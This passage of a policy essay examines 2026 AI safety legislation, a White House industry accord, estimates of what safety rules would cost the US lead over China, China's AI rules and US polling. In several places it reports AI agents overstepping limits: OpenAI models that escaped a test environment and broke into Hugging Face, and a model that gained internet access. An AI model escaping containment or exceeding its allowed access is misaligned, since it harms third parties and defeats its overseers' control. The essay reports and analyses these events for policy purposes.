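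Amodei warns both that AI might escape human control and that an authoritarian government might use it to dominate others. These warnings are hard to reconcile, because a government can only use a system that obeys it. If the most advanced systems obey nobody, being the first to build them is mainly a danger to the builder and its neighbors. Amadori and colleagues made the same point about the dominance doctrine. Amodei could reply that control is a matter of degree. The models that broke into Hugging Face were useful products that misbehaved in one setting, and a government could do great harm with a system that obeys it most of the time.

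Hacking is Amodei's best example for answering the question about marginal advantages. A government that had sole access to a model like Mythos for even a few months could break into many networks before their owners fixed the flaws. A short lead can therefore matter for one capability, but this doesn't show that the leader would dominate a country with its own nuclear weapons, and the advantage shrinks as defenders get similar tools.

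Bauschard's question about China's reaction also matters in deciding how large a lead to aim for. A government that expects a rival's AI to disable its defenses has a reason to steal or sabotage the technology before that happens. A two-year lead may allow more time for safety research than a six-month lead, but it may also be more likely to provoke a crisis.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and to Amodei's role in particular. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf saw this as a reason to give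 Amodei less power, even if his concern was sincere.

Karpf's objection makes commercial sense, because a limit on everyone's speed makes it harder for the companies behind to catch up, so the leader gives up less than the others. The objection is weaker against the evaluators, because Amodei wanted governments to require them and outsiders to do the checking. It is stronger against a private agreement on speed, in which a few competitors would decide a question that affects everyone.

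Four days after the essay appeared, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate about the same issue. The signers ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. According to ARI (2026), which published the letter, they wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory standards, with independent audits and with states free to go further. They never mentioned China. They called American laboratories "global leaders in innovation" but said the companies could not be trusted to write the rules that protect public safety.

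Anthropic's lobbying the following month strengthened Karpf's case. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. Hashim thought the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and that it seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company had promised to revise the draft.

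In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He again ruled out a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The principles are more ambitious than his company's leaked draft bill, as critics described it, so lawmakers have to guess which one the company will lobby for.

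### An agreement with Beijing

If China slowed down too, the objection about the lead would mostly disappear. Amodei restated his third step in November, saying the United States should seek to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry treated the September essay as a Cold War script. Amodei was asking for limits on the pace of AI and for a ban on selling China the chips it needs to catch up. To Beijing, this combination could look like a request to accept second place permanently. Karpf had the same suspicion about Anthropic and its competitors.

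A country can negotiate with a rival while denying it technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for decades, yet Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear missiles. By then, however, the two arsenals were roughly comparable, so each side had something to give up. Anthropic argued in May that a longer American lead would bring more influence over Beijing. But if China were far behind, agreeing to limits would mean giving up its chance to catch up, and it might refuse for that reason.

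Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation.

A hotline could be useful after an event like the one at Hugging Face. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a call from Washington could correct the mistake. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, so it does little to answer people who fear that China would use an American slowdown to catch up.

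An agreement on pace would need a way to check compliance, and Amodei's first step, giving evaluators employee-like access, is hard to extend across borders. It works inside a company because the evaluators share its legal system and can sign its confidentiality agreements. A Chinese evaluator with the same access to an American laboratory would be well placed to steal its models, and Beijing would have the same worry about an American evaluator at a laboratory in Hangzhou. Governments might instead monitor large data centers, which are hard to hide, or the chips inside them. That would show how much computing power a country uses but not whether its models are safe.

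### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed what the White House called the Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), a change that puts no duty on developers. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

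The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

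Zuckerberg, whom Axios had named among the opponents of Trump's canceled order in May, now spoke at the White House in favor of several layers of audits. He said the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. That reason is close to what Vance's critics had been saying since Paris, and it has nothing to do with China. It also suits a company that wants people to use its products.

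On October 4 Trump announced a task force to deal with the AI industry, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to regulate private business. His appointment fits the security argument behind the June order, which also relied on an intelligence agency, the NSA. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which asked the White House in 2025 not to regulate how developers build models.

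The accord had no dates at first. In early December, after a meeting with the SI Force, the companies accepted some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gave the list that the White House had published on X:

- By December 31, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timeline for technical safety controls.
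- By January 31, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies promised to hire the auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its own auditors, a weakness that financial auditing has struggled with for decades. Because the pledges are voluntary, the government cannot enforce them directly. It might be able to do so indirectly, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead the public about what they do.

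It is less clear whether the administration was also approving individual models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". On paper, however, the June 2 order made review voluntary.

But the Fable 5 shutdown ten days later showed developers how much the government could do outside that order. Developers may therefore treat a voluntary review as a condition of release. If one refused, the government would most likely use export control law again, which contains no published standard for a safe model. Its authority would then rest on the security argument, as it did in June, although the danger might have little to do with China.

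### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

The bills developed quickly from the compromise that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. On July 23 they and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte said that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He was using American leadership in AI as an argument for a safety law, assuming that one predictable national rule costs companies less than many state ones.

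In September, senators from both parties were preparing their own bill, which Gold expected as early as the middle of the month (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). By December the most serious proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, California Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft.

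All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues in Transformer, a newsletter that favors stronger rules.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
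| **Who tests the models** | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Power over releases** | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a model; tests also come before a company uses it internally |
| **Safety standards** | None that are binding | Approval is a condition of release | Set by the government and binding |
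| **Limits on the speed of progress** | No | No | Yes, if CAISI requires them |
| **Stronger state laws** | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Schiff's bill has the clearest answer to the complaint that the White House decides case by case, because a license comes with a procedure that a court can review. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that voluntary commitments were not enough, citing agents that had slipped out of their developers' control and Congress's failure to act on social media and on foreign interference online. He praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring all the companies to have them. He listed national security among the things at stake, but his argument was about private companies regulating themselves and did not depend on a race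 with China.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's request. It would let CAISI make companies accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people, which would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

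The argument about protecting America's lead over China applies fully to this power, because a cap on growth would bind OpenAI but not DeepSeek. The sponsors let CAISI require limits without setting a speed in the law, so officials can take a shrinking lead into account. This also gives companies a continuing reason to lobby for looser limits by pointing to the latest Chinese model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after passage, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, most of the rules would have started in June 2028, after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei warned about in September 2026.

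None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. In June, Trahan had accepted a three-year preemption of state laws to win Republican support. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan said the two were still talking. Dropping preemption answered the objection that the federal standard would stop states from setting stricter rules, but the FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican sponsors as a result.

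Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses after winning the midterm elections. It will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In the first week of December, lawmakers were angrier about chips than about AI models. At hearings in both chambers, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues. Enforcing the chip controls also matters to the safety bills, because chips that reach Chinese laboratories shorten the lead over China that Amodei wants to use to slow down.

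## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

When Trump called off his first order on model reviews in May 2026, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He did not estimate how much the reviews would have reduced that lead, and few of the politicians who made the same argument before him had tried. An estimate has to start with the size of the lead, which depends on what the two countries are competing for.

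### How large the lead is

The lead usually means the capability of the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Later estimates are similar or slightly lower. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

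Some press reports give much smaller figures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. These percentages are differences in performance scores, which don't convert neatly into months and tend to shrink as both countries' models near the top of a test.

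The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the test. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that a new Chinese model had matched an American one within 93 days but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a different index.

All of these comparisons use released models. Anthropic had Mythos before it told the public, and other American companies keep stronger models in-house, so the lead inside the laboratories is probably somewhat longer.

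The lead in computing power is much larger. Wang estimated that the United States has about seven times China's capacity, and Parrack (2026) put the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organization Forethought. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

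Epoch AI also examined one of the largest AI data centers in China, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from the capacity of the cooling equipment visible in satellite images that four buildings could supply AI computers with 286 megawatts of power. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three buildings already running hold about 113,000 chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger.

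The estimate is rough. Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The 7 percent figure compares two sites, so it doesn't give the ratio between the two countries. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. China's total is closer to America's than that because its companies also use Nvidia chips that they stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad.

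Adoption is harder to measure, and the United States may not be ahead. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that American companies earn far more from their models and that four of them planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years. But he said that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on platforms like Hugging Face, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Chinese policymakers are concentrating on factories, robots and public services, where they expect their manufacturing strength to help.

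*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) describes two races. American companies are competing to build the most capable system regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are competing to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. A rule that delays the next American frontier model could therefore set the United States back somewhat in the race for capability but have almost no effect on the race for users.

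### A calculation of the cost

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports safety rules, made an explicit estimate in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. It has six steps:

1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth one to two years.
2. The quality of a model depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, so the advantage in chips becomes an advantage in models.
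3. The main proposals at the time were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal plan by Dean Ball. They would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Two nonprofits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, so he allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work.
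4. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes the testing at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent overall.
5. He expected safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and for a way to track the location of chips, which might add another 1 percent.
6. With training 2 percent more expensive, an American company could build a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

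Alexander's figures can also be converted into time. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and every doubling adds the same amount of time, a 2 percent cost shortens the lead by about three to six days. The same method works for larger costs and for chip sales to China, which he considered a far bigger threat. He cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that allowing sales of advanced chips would reduce the American advantage to about twofold.

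| | **Advantage left, starting from tenfold** | **Lead used up** |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules add 2 percent to training costs** | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| **Rules add 10 percent** | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| **Rules double the cost** | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| **The US sells China advanced chips** | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The training cost is the input most likely to be wrong, because tens of billions of dollars is a lot for one model. If GPT-6 cost a tenth of his lower figure, or $2.5 billion, the tests alone would add 1 percent to the cost. With the same tenfold allowance for staff and delay, the first round of rules would add 10 percent. That is still only a few weeks, but it is no longer trivial compared with a lead of about seven months.

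The second step is also weak. If tenfold computing power were worth one to two years, Chinese models would be further behind than they are, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said Chinese laboratories have also become more efficient. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that copying would produce such a steady gap of a few months, while independent research would be unlikely to. Chan thought copying could improve a model only so far, and pointed to original methods that Chinese researchers have published.

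This makes the American lead less secure than Alexander suggested, but it doesn't mean that safety rules would shorten it by more. If tenfold computing power is worth only seven months, a 2 percent cost would take about two days off the lead.

Lohn thought frontier developers could afford the rules because of their size. SB 53's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and he told a congressional commission that some spending on security and compliance would not overburden companies that large.

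Opponents of regulation have published much larger estimates, but for much broader laws. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that later criticized the chip controls, estimated that the European Union's draft AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. It also estimated that a small business using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the cost study behind these figures, replied that the Center had applied the costs of high-risk systems too widely. The figures also assumed that companies had none of the required safeguards in place.

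Alexander and the Center mostly estimated different costs. Alexander counted what a few giant companies would pay out of their training budgets, while the Center counted what thousands of ordinary businesses would pay to use AI. A law like the AI Act could therefore cost as much as the Center feared without making SB 53 any more expensive.

### Chip sales as a comparison

The figures for chip sales are uncertain too, since they depend on how many chips China would buy and how well its companies would use them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But according to testimony by the commerce secretary that Lohn cited, Chinese companies had bought none of the newly permitted chips by April 2026 because Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese ones.

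Alexander used the comparison to question whether people who oppose safety rules because of China are consistent. He pointed out that David Sacks, who would later help persuade Trump to cancel the May order, had worked to loosen chip controls. Sacks could answer that chip sales keep China dependent on American suppliers. Alexander thought this naive, since China has made its own chip industry a national priority and would keep developing it while buying American chips. Even if Sacks is right, a few percent added to training costs is small in comparison.

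### What a 30-day or 90-day review takes up

Extra spending can't easily make up for a delay, so a mandatory pause needs its own estimate. The order Trump signed in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days to review a new model, and the draft he rejected allowed 90. Reviews under the order are voluntary, but suppose every frontier model had to go through one.

If the review delays only the public release, the developer keeps working on the next model, so its lead in development stays the same while its lead in publicly available models shrinks. A 30-day review would reduce a seven-month lead to about six months, and a 90-day review would reduce it to about four. The loss doesn't grow with each new model, because every release is delayed by the same amount. It may even be smaller than these figures suggest, since Chinese laboratories can't train on a model's outputs while nobody outside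 the company can use it.

If each review also delays work on the next model, the loss grows. With a 30-day review, a company that normally finishes a new model every six months would need seven, losing a month of its lead each time. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month lead would be gone after seven models.

| | **30-day review** | **90-day review** |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of a seven-month lead, one model** | 14 percent | 43 percent |
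| **Share of a four-month lead, one model** | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| **Time until a seven-month lead is gone, if each review delays the next model** | 49 months | 21 months |
| **Time until a four-month lead is gone, if each review delays the next model** | 28 months | 12 months |

The effect on the American lead therefore depends much more on what the developer may do during a review than on whether there is one. Developers usually start on the next model before they release the last one, so a review before public release should mostly resemble the first case. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research on their successors. If a company had to wait for approval before its own staff could use a new model, as it might under the SAFE AI Act, the review would delay research directly.

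That creates a conflict between speed and safety. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping a test environment, and a review just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. A review before internal use might have helped, but that kind causes the longest delays. One compromise would be to let a company use its new model for research under close monitoring while the government tests it.

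Accidents also cause delays. Parrack argued that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. In November OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them got limited access to the internet. That pause lasted about twice as long as the three to six days implied by Alexander's 2 percent. Parrack's conclusion that a slower pace might lose no time overall is harder to accept, because it assumes that going slower would have prevented the failures. It might have prevented some, but companies learn about others only by building the system.

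### Four objections

Opponents of the rules can answer that Alexander counted the cost of one set of rules, while companies may face many. If ten states each demanded separate tests at his figure of $25 million, the total would be $250 million, 1 percent of his lower figure for training GPT-6. In practice, a company could send much the same test results to all ten, and the California and New York laws are nearly identical. The objection is much stronger against laws on everyday uses of AI, because a small business may have customers in many states but no lawyer.

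A related objection is that rules slow adoption, an effect that calculations of training costs leave out. Alexander agreed, and gave the example of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would require institutions that use AI to make decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. He expected some small organizations to give up on AI and some start-ups to fail, which would slow adoption, the part of the contest where China is strongest.

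But he was dismissive of the law's purpose, and someone rejected for a job by a faulty program may think an appeal is worth some delay. Rules also don't always discourage use. Wang cited a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, and he blamed American laboratories for frightening the public. If fear is holding Americans back, credible safety rules might speed up adoption, but nobody has measured this.

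Alexander didn't consider that safety rules for frontier models could affect adoption by discouraging open models. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a strict review or broad liability would discourage open models more than closed ones. American companies already release few strong open models, and Chan said this gap gives Chinese developers an important channel to users around the world. A law could limit this effect by applying the strictest tests only to open models near the frontier.

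The third objection is that small rules lead to bigger ones, and later events have supported it more than they have supported Alexander's forecast. He expected the next round to consist of audits and chip tracking, at a cost of perhaps another 1 percent, and said that most people who discussed a pause wanted one that included China. A year later, members of Congress had proposed mandatory approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve, which could cost far more than 2 percent.

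But SB 53 didn't lead to these proposals, which followed Mythos and the summer's break-ins. Their supporters could have made the same case if California had passed nothing. Alexander had also warned that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so modest rules that prevent one could spare the industry harsher rules later. The events of 2026 fit that warning about as well as they fit the fear that rules will keep growing, though SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

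Finally, opponents can say that a lead of a few months is too small to give any of it up. Parrack replied that America's real advantage is its computing power, and that a lead in research can be rebuilt. He estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security work.

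Parrack's reply fails if China combines the resources of its companies. If three or four leading Chinese laboratories of similar size pooled their chips, they would have about as much computing power as one American laboratory. American companies could pool theirs too, but antitrust law and commercial rivalry make that harder. The reply also depends on export controls, which have not always kept chips out of China.

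Whether a narrow lead would survive a slowdown also depends on where Chinese capability comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguished what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, data and staff, which an American slowdown would not affect, from what they get through smuggling, espionage and training on the outputs of American models (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, 2026). They thought training on American outputs deserved the most attention, because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop.

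Some security rules could even help the United States. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, thought the companies probably didn't protect their model weights well enough. A rule that forced them to improve would make the lead harder to steal. Alexander therefore thought it was too early to know whether safety rules would hurt or help the United States against China. But existing state laws do little to improve security. SB 53 makes a company publish how it protects its weights but doesn't set a standard, and Lohn called its security requirements abstract and wanted more specific federal ones.

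Some writers who take the contest seriously would accept a slower pace under some conditions. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) set two conditions, that the United States stay ahead and that Washington get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argued that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. Chan likewise thought Chinese policymakers were more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in AGI, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building it. These accounts of China's intentions give reason to doubt that a short delay would lose the United States its lead, but governments can change their intentions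 quickly.

### The rules Chinese companies already follow

China had binding rules for chatbots before the United States did, though people who argue that safety rules would cost the United States its lead usually assume that Chinese developers work without rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, has required companies with influential recommendation algorithms to register them since March 2022. Its rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, and the rules on generative AI that it issued with other agencies took effect that August.

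Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. The company tests its own system and sends the results to the provincial office, which forwards the application to Beijing. Officials can ask for changes or put test questions to the model themselves.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires a company's staff to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit is there because a model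 that refused everything would meet the 95 percent requirement.

In September 2025 China added rules requiring companies to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check for these labels.

Censorship is only part of China's 2024 standard, which lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image, although that group also includes terrorism and pornography. The other 23 include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine, problems that many American legislators also want companies to address. None of the 31 deals specifically with a model that helps design a weapon or escapes human control.

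Chinese authorities do discuss those dangers. A government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later, covering misuse for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as loss of control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments on testing and security that resemble the ones American companies made at the White House in 2023. But the framework isn't binding, the commitments are voluntary, and in 2025 the government dropped a general AI law from its legislative plans.

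China enforces its AI rules, and registration is a real barrier to releasing a product. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August. The regulator had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025. In the first stage of a campaign that began that April, officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that cloned people's faces or voices without consent.

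China's regulator has been more lenient where strict rules might slow the industry. A draft of the 2023 rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version asked them to take effective measures to improve its quality. The final version also exempted research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory in Hangzhou can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it.

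The results fit these priorities. Chinese chatbots reliably avoid forbidden political subjects, but Chan told Congress that tests by CAISI and others had found Chinese models behind American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to tricks that get around safeguards. A company could pass a security assessment made up mainly of questions about politics, privacy and discrimination without fixing these weaknesses.

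China imposes stricter controls on chatbots before launch than any American law does, so the claim that it races without rules is wrong about chatbots. The claim is closer to the truth about the dangers that worried Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. Even on those dangers, American developers had no binding rules until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the two countries were not far apart.

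China's record also gives some evidence about how much rules slow companies down. Chinese companies stayed within months of the frontier even though their chatbots had to pass a review before public launch. Baidu released an improved version of Ernie's underlying model in June 2023, while it was still waiting for permission to open the chatbot to everyone, so the review seems to have delayed only the public release. The rules may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how much faster they would have moved without them.

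### Whether American rules would copy China's

In April 2024 Rijul Gupta warned senators against adopting rules that China has put in place. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because governments with very different politics face some of the same problems. Labeling deepfakes is one example, and few people would call it authoritarian. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, as China does, and California passed a disclosure law in 2024.

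SB 53 has little in common with Chinese registration. Under SB 53, companies write their own safety plans, the state can't stop a release, and no official decides which opinions a model may express. The MONITOR Act is closer, since it would prohibit a release without approval. But governments also license airplanes, and requiring approval doesn't by itself make a system like China's. The similarity depends on the grounds on which officials can refuse approval and whether anyone can overrule them. An American company could ask a court to reverse a refusal, and the First Amendment would make it very hard for officials to refuse a model because of the political opinions it expresses.

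Chinese companies have no comparable protection. Wang wrote that the heads of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can't forget what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whose businesses it targeted in a regulatory campaign that began in 2020. Officials who can act outside the published registration rules are a greater danger to them than the rules are.

By that standard, the American measure most like Chinese practice was the private letter of June 12, 2026, that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

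## What voters make of the China argument

Politicians who warn that safety rules would help China seldom say whether voters agree, but pollsters have asked. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most also want rules for it. When pollsters make them choose, most choose the rules. It is harder to tell whether they would still do so during a campaign full of warnings about China.

### Wanting the lead and wanting rules

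In spring 2025 RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed 2,000 adults on its American Life Panel, a standing sample of the population. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 10 on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). When rating their concern about China becoming the leader, 38 percent chose 10. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

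RAND concluded that the public seemed to agree with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top priority. That conclusion goes further than the survey question allows, because respondents rated AI leadership without having to choose between priorities. The same person could give a 10 to AI leadership, cancer research and clean water. RAND also reported no question on safety rules, so its result can't show that voters would give up those rules to stay ahead.

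Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found milder support. Pew, which gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, using a scale with a label for every answer. American leadership was somewhat important to 34 percent and extremely or very important to 43 percent. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two ratings (54 percent to 34), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

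Pew also asked which country was ahead in AI. Thirty-six percent said China and 12 percent said the United States, although American models have led by about seven months on average. The argument for protecting the American lead may sound odd to people who don't think the United States is ahead.

Support for rules is higher, though it too depends on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a phone poll of 1,397 adults conducted from March 19 to 23, 2026. In it, 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025, and 13 percent said it was doing enough. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* asked 1,330 adults a similar question but also let them answer "too much". In that poll, 65 percent of adults and 53 percent of Republicans said the government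 had done too little, while 8 percent of adults said it had done too much. Neither question mentioned China or any other drawback of regulating.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump answered with posts about winning. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control but differed sharply on competition with other countries (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

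### When pollsters make people choose

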